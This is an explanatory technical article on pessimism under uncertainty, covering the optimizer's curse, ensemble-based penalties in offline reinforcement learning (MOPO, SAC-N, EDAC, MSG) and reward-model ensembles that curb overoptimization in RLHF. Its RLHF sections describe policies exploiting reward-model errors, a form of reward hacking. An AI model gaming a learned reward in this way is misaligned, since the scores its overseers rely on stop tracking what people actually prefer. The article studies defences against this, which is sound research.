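# Pessimism under uncertainty: from offline reinforcement learning to reward model overoptimization

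## Why maximizing a learned estimate calls for pessimism

Pessimism under uncertainty is a rule for choosing among options whose values are known only through estimates learned from limited data. The chooser subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty where the data are thin, and takes the option with the highest result. Researchers gave the rule its current form in offline reinforcement learning around 2020. In 2023 Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and David Krueger applied it to training language models on human preferences.

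Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, using a numerical reward. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns actions to states, often with probabilities, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest possible average total reward. An agent that acts while it learns can correct its mistakes, because it tries the actions it overrates and receives poor rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't test actions this way and has only a fixed dataset collected beforehand. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give the examples of medicine and driving, where hospital records and logs of human drivers are plentiful but experiments on patients or in traffic are costly and risky.

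In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a response. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good a response is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) describes the classical pipeline, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm then optimizes the language model against the reward model. A simpler alternative is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Unless the developers collect new comparisons, the human judgments are a fixed dataset, as in offline reinforcement learning. The language model can still generate as many new responses as the developers like, but their scores come from the reward model alone.

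In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of maximizing a learned reward. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization. Lambert, in slides for a course on RLHF, says the same curve recurs in training runs.

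### How maximization selects for error

Part of the explanation is purely statistical. Suppose 100 options all have a true value of zero, and we estimate each one with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The estimates are unbiased, so an option picked at random is as likely to look too good as too bad. But the option with the highest estimate is the one whose noise raised its estimate the most, and on average that estimate exceeds the true value by about 2.5. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (John D. Cook, 2026) puts the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 standard normal draws at 5.015. By symmetry, the highest draw is on average half that gap above zero.

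*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. The effect weakens as the options' true values move further apart. For three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, according to the table in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and the highest estimate then belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the effect weakens more slowly than that article reported.

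With 100 equally good options, the inflated estimate does not make the choice worse. If the noise is the same for every option, the penalty is too, and subtracting it from every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. Pessimism can change a decision only when some estimates are more uncertain than others.

Uneven uncertainty also matters for explaining why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the learned score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If both have mean zero, the expected true reward of a response with learned score s is

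s × Var(reward) / (Var(reward) + Var(noise)).

This is lower than s but always rises with s, so with this kind of noise, true values fall short of their estimates on average, but selecting options with higher estimates still improves the result. When the noise is uneven, selecting higher estimates can make the result worse. Suppose the true values follow a standard normal distribution, half of the options have estimates with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the other half have noise of standard deviation 3. Among options with an estimate of 2, the average true value is about 0.82. Among options with an estimate of 4, it is about 0.41, because nearly all of them come from the noisy half.

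Gao and colleagues attribute most of the observed decline to a related cause, errors on out-of-distribution responses, which are those unlike the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Such an error is systematic rather than random, which will matter for any method that tries to detect it.

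Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model possible responses as independent normal draws, about which the learner has only the results of M pairwise comparisons. They prove that the gain in true reward over the starting model grows at most like the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where K is the allowed KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the best gold score that each reward model could reach followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model and noiseless labels. A curve in plain log M fit nearly as well, with an R² of 0.990, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. The upper bound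 holds however one fits or uses the reward model, so under these assumptions pessimism may help a policy reach the limit set by the data but cannot raise that limit.

### Choosing by a lower bound

A case with two options shows what the penalty does. Option A has a true value of 1.0, and the dataset contains 100 trials of it. Option B has a true value of 0.5, and the dataset contains one trial of it. If the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1, the average for A has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the estimate for B has a standard deviation of 1. In an ordinary dataset, A might average 0.95 and the single trial of B might give 1.6, so the worse option has the higher estimate. Subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate gives lower bounds of 0.75 for A and −0.4 for B, so A wins. Over many such datasets, choosing by the plain estimate picks B about 31 percent of the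 time, while choosing by the lower bound picks it about 1 percent of the time. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the central difficulty of offline learning with a picture of the same situation.

Pessimism also rejects good options that have barely been tested, because there is too little data to distinguish them from options that got lucky. If the true value of B had been 1.5, B would have been the right choice, but choosing by the lower bound would have selected it only about 10 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the plain estimate.

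Smith and Winkler recommend another remedy, a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate toward a prior expectation, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. With a prior centered on zero and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for A shrinks to 0.94 and that for B to 0.8, so A is still the better choice. This adjustment is meant to give the best guess of each value instead of a cautious one. It requires a trustworthy prior, whereas pessimism requires a bound on the error.

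Given such a bound, it offers a guarantee. Write v(y) for the true value of option y, e(y) for its estimate and u(y) for the penalty. Suppose that u(y) is at least as large as the absolute error |e(y) − v(y)| at every y, and let c be the option that maximizes e(y) − u(y). Then the true value of c is at least the maximum over y of v(y) − 2u(y). The proof compares c with an arbitrary option y:

1. v(c) ≥ e(c) − u(c), because the estimate at c is too high by at most u(c).
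2. e(c) − u(c) ≥ e(y) − u(y), because c maximizes this quantity.
3. e(y) − u(y) ≥ v(y) − 2u(y), because the estimate at y is too low by at most u(y).

Chaining the three inequalities gives v(c) ≥ v(y) − 2u(y) for every y, including the y that maximizes the right-hand side. In the example, A has a penalty of 0.2, so v(c) is at least 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Without the penalty, the same steps yield only v(c) ≥ v(y) − u(y) − u(c). The last term is a problem because it is the uncertainty at whichever option the maximizer picks, and a maximizer tends to pick options with large errors. The penalty replaces that term with the uncertainty at a good option, which may be small even if most other options are poorly understood.

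The guarantee requires u to bound the error at all options at once. A single normally distributed estimate falls within two standard deviations of the true value about 95 percent of the time. For 100 independent estimates, all of them do so in only about 1 percent of datasets, and a joint guarantee at the 95 percent level takes roughly 3.5 standard deviations. If the error at c exceeds u(c) by some amount, the guarantee weakens by that same amount. Such an error is a particular risk at c because c is chosen by maximizing e − u, which is itself a learned score. Maximizing it tends to favor options where the penalty is too small, just as maximizing e tends to favor options where the estimate is too high.

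### Spurious correlation and intrinsic uncertainty

Jin and colleagues carried this reasoning over to decisions with many steps, and in doing so separated the losses that pessimism can prevent from those it cannot. Their decomposition is easiest to see for a single decision. Let b be the truly best option and c the chosen one. The loss v(b) − v(c) is then the sum of three parts:

- e(c) − v(c), the amount by which the estimate flatters the chosen option. Jin and colleagues call it spurious correlation.
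- v(b) − e(b), the amount by which the estimate undersells the best option. They call it intrinsic uncertainty.
- e(b) − e(c), the optimization error, which is never positive if c has the highest estimate.

In the unlucky dataset above, the plain maximizer chose B and lost 0.5, which splits into 1.1 + 0.05 − 0.65. Almost all of the loss comes from overestimating B. The term "spurious correlation" means that the choice and the error depend on the same data. The errors at the chosen option would average to zero if the choice were independent of the noise, but they do not because the noise influences the choice.

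We now maximize the penalized estimate e − u instead of e. When u bounds the error, the penalized estimate never exceeds the true value, so the spurious correlation term can no longer add to the loss, but the intrinsic uncertainty term grows to at most 2u(b). In the multi-step version, the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take. This bound holds with the same probability that the penalties bound the error everywhere. It does not depend on data from other paths, so a dataset can leave most of the environment unexplored and still be good enough if it covers what the best policy would do. In the simplest setting, with finitely many states and actions and deterministic transitions, the penalty at each step shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the data contain the best action there.

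Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can eliminate the remaining term when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. For any algorithm, there is some problem and some dataset on which the expected loss, measured relative to the coverage of the best path, stays above a fixed constant. Their pessimistic algorithm matches that limit up to a logarithm and factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The result concerns the worst case, and a bolder rule may well do better on a particular problem, as it did in the version of the example with a good option B. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that pessimism is optimal under one specific criterion, which weights each problem by how hard it is to estimate the value of the best choice.

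### Deep ensembles as a measure of uncertainty

For linear problems, Jin and colleagues give a formula for a valid penalty. Deng and colleagues point out that neither such a formula nor a usable count of how often each situation occurred is available for deep networks. Practical methods therefore estimate the uncertainty, often with an ensemble. The offline method MOPO trains several networks to predict the next state and bases its penalty on the largest standard deviation any of them predicts, while Coste and colleagues use the disagreement among several reward models. The standard recipe for training an ensemble comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016).

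Each network in a deep ensemble outputs a whole distribution instead of a single prediction. For a numerical target y that means two outputs for every input x, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimizes

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x).

The second term penalizes a network that predicts a small variance and misses, and the first penalizes one that always predicts a large variance. This loss is a proper scoring rule, so a network achieves the best expected score only by predicting the true distribution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several such networks independently, five by default, on the full dataset. The networks differ only in their random initial weights and in the order of the data. Giving each network its own resampled dataset, a common way to make ensembles diverse, hurt performance in their experiments, perhaps because such a sample contains only about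 63 percent of the distinct data points. Optional adversarial training, which adds inputs slightly altered to raise the loss, helped on some datasets and mattered less as the ensemble grew.

The ensemble's prediction is the equal-weight mixture of its members' distributions. Its variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the σ²(x) + variance of the μ(x) across members.

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcomes, which more data would not remove. The second reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. If five networks predict means of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the second part is 0.004. If they predict 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 2, although the average prediction is the same. Pessimism about an expected reward mainly requires the epistemic part, because random variation in individual payoffs does not mislead a maximizer of averages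 when the average is well known.

An ensemble of reward models that each output one score supplies only the second part, the variance of the predictions across models. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested using this variance alone as the uncertainty, with five networks trained on squared error. On a toy curve with 20 data points, it did worse than their full method.

They presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. A Bayesian network starts with a prior distribution over its weights and updates it with the data to get a posterior, which can only be approximated for large networks. A deep ensemble specifies no prior and computes no posterior. Later work interprets an ensemble's members as samples from a posterior, so that their average approximates the Bayesian prediction and their spread approximates posterior uncertainty. Deng and colleagues interpret ensembles this way,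 though they use bootstrapped ensembles, in which each member is trained on a different resampled dataset. The interpretation is even less exact for deep ensembles, because nothing in the method ensures that training from random starting points produces networks in proportion to their posterior probability. Deng and colleagues also found that bootstrapped ensembles alone did not estimate uncertainty well enough for offline learning, so they had to keep the policy close to the data early in training.

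Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested their ensembles on unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of letters in the same image format. No digit label is right for a letter, so a good classifier should spread its probability widely across the digits. The ensemble did this, and more so as networks were added, while MC-dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, stayed confident on some of the letters. The results were similar for networks trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on photographs of objects, and for networks trained on dogs and tested on other ImageNet categories.

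These results are encouraging, but they are observations and don't establish the bound that the guarantee requires. The paper says that it is "not obvious when and why" an ensemble should produce good uncertainty estimates, and that even exact Bayesian averaging need not be robust when the inputs shift. In the letter test, the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Their agreement tracked resemblance to the training data, even though their answer was wrong. The unfamiliar images in these tests also came from existing collections, and nobody had selected them for a high score. The paper calls adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network, "a particularly hard case" of unfamiliar data. Optimizing a policy against a reward model is closer to that case than to the letter test, because the optimization favors whatever responses score highest.

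## Ensemble penalties in offline reinforcement learning

In a task with many steps, an action affects later states as well as the immediate reward, so a small early error can grow. Some researchers subtract the uncertainty penalty from the rewards inside a learned simulation of the environment, and others subtract it from estimates of an action's total future reward.

### A penalty on simulated rewards

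*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) takes the first approach. It trains a dynamics model on the recorded data to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. The policy then trains on rollouts, which are short episodes that the model simulates from recorded starting states. There it can try actions that are not in the data, but it can also learn to exploit situations where the model wrongly predicts a good outcome.

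Write J(π) for the true expected total reward of a policy π. Rewards t steps ahead count γ^t as much as immediate ones, where γ is slightly below 1. Yu and colleagues derive their penalty in four steps:

1. The model's estimate of J(π) is wrong by γ times the sum of the one-step errors along a simulated episode, discounted in the same way. The error at a step is the difference between the average true value of the next states the model predicts and that of the next states the environment would produce.
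2. The true values are unknown, but if no reward is larger than r_max in size, no state's value is larger than r_max/(1 − γ). The one-step error is therefore at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state.
3. An admissible error estimator is a function u(s, a) that is at least as large as this distance for every state s and action a.
4. The penalized reward is r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ). With this reward, a policy's total in the model never exceeds its true total.

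The three inequalities behind the one-step guarantee now give a theorem about whole policies. If π̂ has the highest penalized total in the model, then

J(π̂) ≥ sup over π of [J(π) − 2λε(π)],

where ε(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along the simulated episodes of π, and sup means the highest value that any policy attains (or approaches). The policy that collected the data should have a small ε, so π̂ should do about as well as that policy or better. The theorem also lets π̂ leave the data at no cost wherever the model remains accurate.

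The constants are large, however. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99 r_max. If u is 0.01 at every step, ε is 1 and the theorem subtracts 198 r_max, although the best and worst possible totals differ by only 200 r_max. The theorem justifies the form of the penalty more than it predicts how well a trained policy will do.

### The penalty MOPO uses in practice

Computing a valid u would require knowing the true dynamics. Yu and colleagues instead train an ensemble of seven networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the next state and reward, and generate rollouts with the five that predict held-out data best. Their penalty is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. The formula does not compare the members' predictions with each other, although *UNIQ* (2026) describes it as ensemble disagreement. If the members predicted very different next states with small standard deviations,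 the penalty would be small.

MOPO's penalty comes from what work on deep ensembles calls the aleatoric part of the variance, while the theorem requires a bound on model error. The simulated robots in these experiments move deterministically, so a perfect model would predict no variance. The predicted variance can still be useful if networks predict more of it where they fit badly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and tune λ by hand instead of using the theorem's value.

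Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well several penalties rank predictions by their actual error, using rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering. They tested the models on data from other policies and on states visited by policies that had learned to exploit the models. The robots were the two-legged halfcheetah and the one-legged hopper.

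| Penalty | Halfcheetah, other data | Halfcheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The last row combines predicted variance with disagreement, as in the deep ensemble formula, and does best by a small margin. On halfcheetah, all three penalties became less reliable on the exploiting policies, which are the most important ones to penalize. Their reliability did not drop on hopper.

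Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the penalty-free method it builds on, using the D4RL benchmark datasets. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO had the higher average on 11 of 12 datasets. The largest gap was on halfcheetah medium-expert, which mixes data from an expert and a weaker policy. MOPO scored 63.3 on it and MBPO scored 9.7, though MOPO's results varied widely across training runs, with a standard deviation of 38.

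Yu and colleagues also built tasks that require behavior outside the data. In halfcheetah-jump, the data came from a robot learning to run, but the new reward favored jumping. MOPO averaged a total reward of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best episode in the data. In another task, the data came from a four-legged robot running straight ahead, but the robot now had to run at an angle. MOPO beat the best recorded episode at 30 degrees but fell well short of it at 60 and 90 degrees.

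The comparison with MBPO does not isolate the penalty's effect, so Yu and colleagues also tested MOPO without it. On halfcheetah-jump the average return fell to −981, with a standard deviation of 5,625, while on a standard halfcheetah dataset it hardly changed. Penalizing ensemble disagreement instead worked about as well as MOPO's penalty on two standard datasets and somewhat worse on the two new tasks. These results support penalizing uncertainty when a policy has to go beyond the data, but they do not show that disagreement is the best measure of uncertainty.

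On hopper medium-expert, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0, while a policy that simply imitated the data scored 111.9. With a valid penalty and full optimization, the theorem would rule out such a gap between MOPO and the imitating policy unless the latter had a large expected uncertainty. MOPO's poor result was largely due to tuning. Lu and colleagues kept the same type of penalty and raised MOPO's score on this dataset from 24.9 in their own implementation to 105.8, using a penalty weight of about 39 instead of 1, rollouts of 43 steps instead of 5, and 12 models.

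Tuning is difficult because a truly offline learner cannot test settings in the real environment. Yu and colleagues tried several penalty weights and rollout lengths on each D4RL dataset and reported the best final performance. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found that researchers in many of the field's papers tune with online tests and don't document how many they ran. Differences between published scores may therefore partly reflect how much tuning each method received.

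### The minimum of many Q-values

The second approach needs no dynamics model. It estimates each action's Q-value, the expected total future reward of taking that action in a state and then following the policy. For a recorded step from state s to state s′ with action a and reward r, training moves Q(s, a) toward the target r + γQ(s′, a′). The dataset supplies r and s′, but the policy chooses a′, and it may choose an action that the dataset doesn't include for that state. The policy tends to pick actions whose Q-values are too high, and these overestimates enter the target and spread to earlier states.

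Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, limits overestimation by training two Q-networks and using the lower of their values. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) used N networks instead of two and called the result SAC-N. SAC-N uses the lowest of the N values both when computing targets and when improving the policy.

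The minimum works as a lower confidence bound. If the N values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, their expected minimum is approximately m − c(N)σ, where

c(N) = Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1))

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. (Here π is the number 3.14…, not a policy.) The value of c is about 1.2 for 5 networks, 1.6 for 10 and 3.0 for 500. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse.

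An and colleagues tested SAC-N on 18 D4RL datasets, where it averaged 84.5, compared with 16.2 for ordinary SAC. CQL, a leading earlier method that trains Q-values to be lower for actions outside the data, averaged 73.7 in their runs. On hopper-medium, ordinary SAC scored 0.8 and SAC-N scored 100.3, but SAC-N needed 500 networks. It used 10 networks on the halfcheetah datasets and 200 to 500 on the hopper datasets.

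An and colleagues attribute the need for so many networks to a lack of diversity among them. Suppose three networks all assign a value of 10 to a recorded action. If we change the action in one direction, all three predict a gain of 1 per unit. In another direction, they predict changes of −1, 0 and 1 per unit. After two units, the minimum prediction is 12 in the first direction and 8 in the second. The policy therefore moves in the first direction, although the data may contain no information about what happens there.

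In general, near a recorded action on which the networks agree, the variance of their predictions after a step of size k in direction w is approximately

k² × the variance of the networks' slopes in direction w.

Each Q-network's gradient with respect to the action determines the slope of its value estimate in each direction. An and colleagues prove that if all the gradients point in nearly the same direction, there is at least one direction in which the variance of these slopes across the ensemble is close to zero. Adding networks strengthens the penalty only where the networks disagree.

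An and colleagues' second method, EDAC, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes similarity between the networks' gradients at recorded actions. They report that fewer than 50 networks were enough on the hopper tasks, although their main results for those tasks use 50. EDAC's average score was 85.2, about the same as SAC-N's. On hopper-medium, EDAC used 1.8 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 5.1 for SAC-N.

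They also tried directly increasing the variance of the Q-values at recorded actions. On the one dataset they report, the estimates either exploded or became far too low. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 in EDAC. A penalty depends on the gap between these two values, which was only about half as large as in EDAC.

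### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N and EDAC train all networks toward the same target, which uses the minimum of the ensemble's estimates of the next Q-value. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that such shared pessimistic targets can make the final estimates optimistic. They propose instead that each network compute its target from its own estimate of the next Q-value. They apply the penalty only when improving the policy, using the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation.

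Sharing targets across an ensemble can raise some value estimates that the penalty was meant to lower. A network's predictions depend on each other, so lowering the target for one action can raise the prediction for another. In an analysis of very wide networks, independent and shared targets give the same average estimate and differ only in the order of two operations. The independent version spreads each network's deviations through the later steps, then takes the standard deviation across networks. The shared version takes the standard deviations first, then spreads them through the later steps, sometimes with negative weights.

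For example, suppose the deviations at two actions have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, and they affect a third action with weights of 1 and −0.8. With shared targets, the penalty at the third action is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Subtracting this negative penalty raises the estimate, so the action gets a bonus for being uncertain. With independent targets, the penalty is the standard deviation of the combined deviation, which cannot be negative. In this example it is about 0.94 if the two deviations are uncorrelated.

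Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 toy simulations with linear models and small random datasets. In 221 of them, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one state-action pair. The problem can therefore arise without very wide networks, but the simulations don't measure how much it harms a policy in a realistic task.

In their benchmarks, sharing targets did the most harm on the antmaze tasks, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only near the goal. Both versions with shared targets, one using the minimum and one using the mean minus a standard deviation, failed completely with 4 networks and with 64. MSG, which uses independent targets, scored 72.6 on one of the large mazes, where the best earlier result they list was 39.6. On the easier locomotion tasks, the shared minimum matched MSG with 4 networks, but its scores dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets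 with 64. An and colleagues had obtained some of their best scores using the shared minimum with hundreds of networks, so the effect of sharing seems to depend on the task and on other details of training.

MSG subtracts four or eight standard deviations. If the Q-values were normally distributed, taking the minimum over an ensemble would require about 19,000 networks to subtract even four. The size of the penalty is therefore a tuned setting, not a verified confidence level. For some datasets MSG also needs an extra term, modeled on CQL, that lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this term useful when the data contain only expert behavior, and suggest that an ensemble trained without bad actions can't predict their values accurately.

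Training 64 separate networks was about a ninth as fast as training one. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tested three designs that use less compute, in which the members share most of their weights. The simplest, a multi-head ensemble, is a single network with a separate output for each member. With 64 members, it trained at 88 percent of the speed of one ordinary network. The three designs were competitive on the locomotion tasks but failed with most settings in the mazes. Good results on easy benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that an ensemble with shared weights can replace separate networks.

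### Using uncertainty without subtracting a penalty

*Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) uses uncertainty to weight each training sample. Its method, UWAC, runs a Q-network 100 times with MC-dropout and measures the variance of the outputs. It then multiplies the squared error for each target by β/variance, where β is a constant, and weights the samples used to improve the policy in the same way.

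If a target has a value of 10 and a variance of 4, a method that subtracts two standard deviations lowers it to 6. UWAC leaves it at 10 but gives it a quarter of the weight of a target with variance 1. An uncertain overestimate therefore spreads more slowly, but the weighting does not lower it. Despite its similar name, the uncertainty-weighted optimization of Coste and colleagues subtracts a penalty.

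UWAC also builds on BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, so the weighting is not its only safeguard. When Wu and colleagues compared recorded actions with random ones in the same states, the random action had the higher uncertainty in about 85 percent of pairs. Replacing dropout with an ensemble gave similar results. Wu and colleagues report a score of 127.4 on halfcheetah medium-expert, but An and colleagues obtained 47.0 when they reran the method. An and colleagues used a corrected version of the datasets, which may explain part of the difference.

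More recently, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) have questioned whether offline learning needs a penalty at all. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, they treat each member of an ensemble of dynamics models as a possible version of the environment, and train a policy to do well on average across them. The policy remembers what has happened so far, so it can adapt once it is deployed. They illustrate the benefit with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty always plays the first machine, whereas theirs briefly tries the second and keeps playing it if it pays better.

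Across 33 datasets, their method performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods, and it did best on low-quality data, where good actions are rare. It still uses ensemble disagreement, but only to end a simulated rollout when the model becomes too uncertain. In the slot machine example, it beats a penalty only if the agent sees real rewards after deployment, because the agent has to find out whether the second machine is better.

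## How Coste et al. moved the penalty to reward models

A reward model is also an estimate learned from limited data, so the same remedy can apply to it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train k reward models instead of one and optimize the language model against a combination of their scores. For a prompt q and a response a, let R_i(q, a) be the score from model i. They compare three combinations:

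- Mean optimization uses the average score, M(q, a) = (1/k) Σ R_i(q, a).
- Worst-case optimization (WCO) uses the lowest score, min over i of R_i(q, a).
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) uses M(q, a) − λV(q, a), where V(q, a) = (1/k) Σ (R_i(q, a) − M(q, a))² is the variance of the scores and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models score two responses, and λ is 0.5.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | WCO | UWO |
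|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 5.76 | 0 | −1.68 |
| B | 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.004 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A has the higher mean only because the fifth model gave it a 6. If that score is a mistake, mean optimization rewards the policy for exploiting it, though less than training on the fifth model alone would. B scores higher under WCO, and under UWO for any λ above about 0.035. But if the 6 is correct and the zeros are mistakes, both pessimistic objectives score the better response lower.

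UWO subtracts a multiple of the variance, while MSG and similar offline methods subtract a multiple of the standard deviation. UWO's penalty is therefore close to zero for small disagreements and grows quickly for larger ones. In the example, it is 1.2 standard deviations for A and about 0.03 for B. If a model's typical error is about one standard deviation, a penalty with λ = 0.5 offsets that error only when the standard deviation is at least 2. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

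### When the lowest score is safe

Coste and colleagues argue that WCO prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. This must hold for every response the policy can reach, though it can be a different model for each response. The lowest score is then never above the true reward.

Even this does not fully rule out overoptimization. Suppose one response has a true reward of 5 and a lowest score of 1, while another has a true reward of 2 and a lowest score of 2. Moving from the first to the second raises the WCO score but lowers the true reward. The condition guarantees that the true reward is at least as high as the WCO score, but if some model badly underestimates a good response, that response can still score below a worse one.

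The condition is also hard to meet when the optimizer searches widely. If each of five models independently overestimated half of all responses, all five would overestimate about 3 percent of them. That is roughly 390 responses in a sample of 12,500, and choosing the response with the highest WCO score favors these.

Reward models raise a further problem because they learn from comparisons, which determine only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt therefore changes none of its predictions. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 3 points lower than they would be on the other models' scale, and the models otherwise differ by less than 3, WCO uses only that model's scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put all models' scores on a common scale before combining them, but point out that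 this does not automatically remove offsets specific to one prompt.

### Where the objectives came from

For mean optimization and WCO, Coste and colleagues cite two optimization textbooks. One is Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, whose section on robust approximation considers a fitting problem in which the data matrix could take any of k values. One can minimize either the average error over the k cases or the largest error. In the book's example, the ordinary solution has the smallest error when the data are as expected, but its error rises steeply when they are not. The worst-case solution has a larger error when the data are as expected, but its error changes little as the data vary. The solution that minimizes the average squared error falls between these two.

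Coste et al. replace the textbook problem's possible data matrices with reward models and its error with a reward, so the lowest reward takes the place of the largest error. The textbook problem takes the set of possible cases as given, but a trained ensemble may not include a correct reward model.

WCO also takes the minimum separately for each response. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. A policy that gives each response half the time averages 0.5 under either model, so its worst case is 0.5. Its WCO score is 0, because each response's lowest score is 0. WCO is therefore more pessimistic than optimizing the policy's average score under the worst model.

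For UWO, Coste and colleagues cite three papers on reinforcement learning and imitation learning that use uncertainty in different ways. Yu and colleagues subtract an uncertainty penalty from predicted rewards, while Wu and colleagues only give uncertain samples less weight in training.

The third paper, *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* by Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), concerns an agent that learns by imitating an expert's recorded actions. The agent can act in the environment but cannot ask the expert for more demonstrations, and small mistakes may take it into states that the expert never visited. Brantley and colleagues train an ensemble of policies on the demonstrations and use the variance of their action probabilities as a cost. In practice, they set the cost to −1 when the variance is within the normal range for the demonstrations and +1 when it is above that range.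 The agent minimizes this cost along with an ordinary imitation loss, so it learns to return to familiar states. The method has no learned reward from which to subtract the penalty.

Their guarantee depends on how strongly the ensemble disagrees away from the demonstrations. The bound on the agent's loss contains a ratio whose denominator is the ensemble's smallest variance outside a chosen set of states. If the policies agree on unfamiliar states, the ratio can become so large that the bound is useless. UWO likewise needs its reward models to disagree where they are wrong.

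### What changed in the move

In MOPO, the main uncertainty is about what the environment will do next. A language model's next state is just the text so far plus the token it has written, so the dynamics are known and the uncertainty is about the reward.

The ensemble also scores each finished response once, and its scores do not become training targets for the reward models, so errors do not spread as they do in offline Q-learning. The factor 1/(1 − γ) that made MOPO's theoretical penalty so large is unnecessary. If the penalty bounds the score's error, the three-step argument for choosing a single option applies directly to choosing a response.

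Coste and colleagues call their setting offline RLHF because people don't judge the policy's new responses. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that online algorithms often raise uncertain estimates, since trying uncertain options can produce information, but that the same optimism offline leads to confident choices with little support in the data. In offline RLHF, writing an unusual response and scoring it with the same reward models reveals nothing new about what people prefer. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would help as much if people labeled new responses during training.

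The worst-case idea has since spread to training without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, and the model's probabilities imply a reward for each response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several such models and, citing Coste and colleagues, uses the lowest implied reward.

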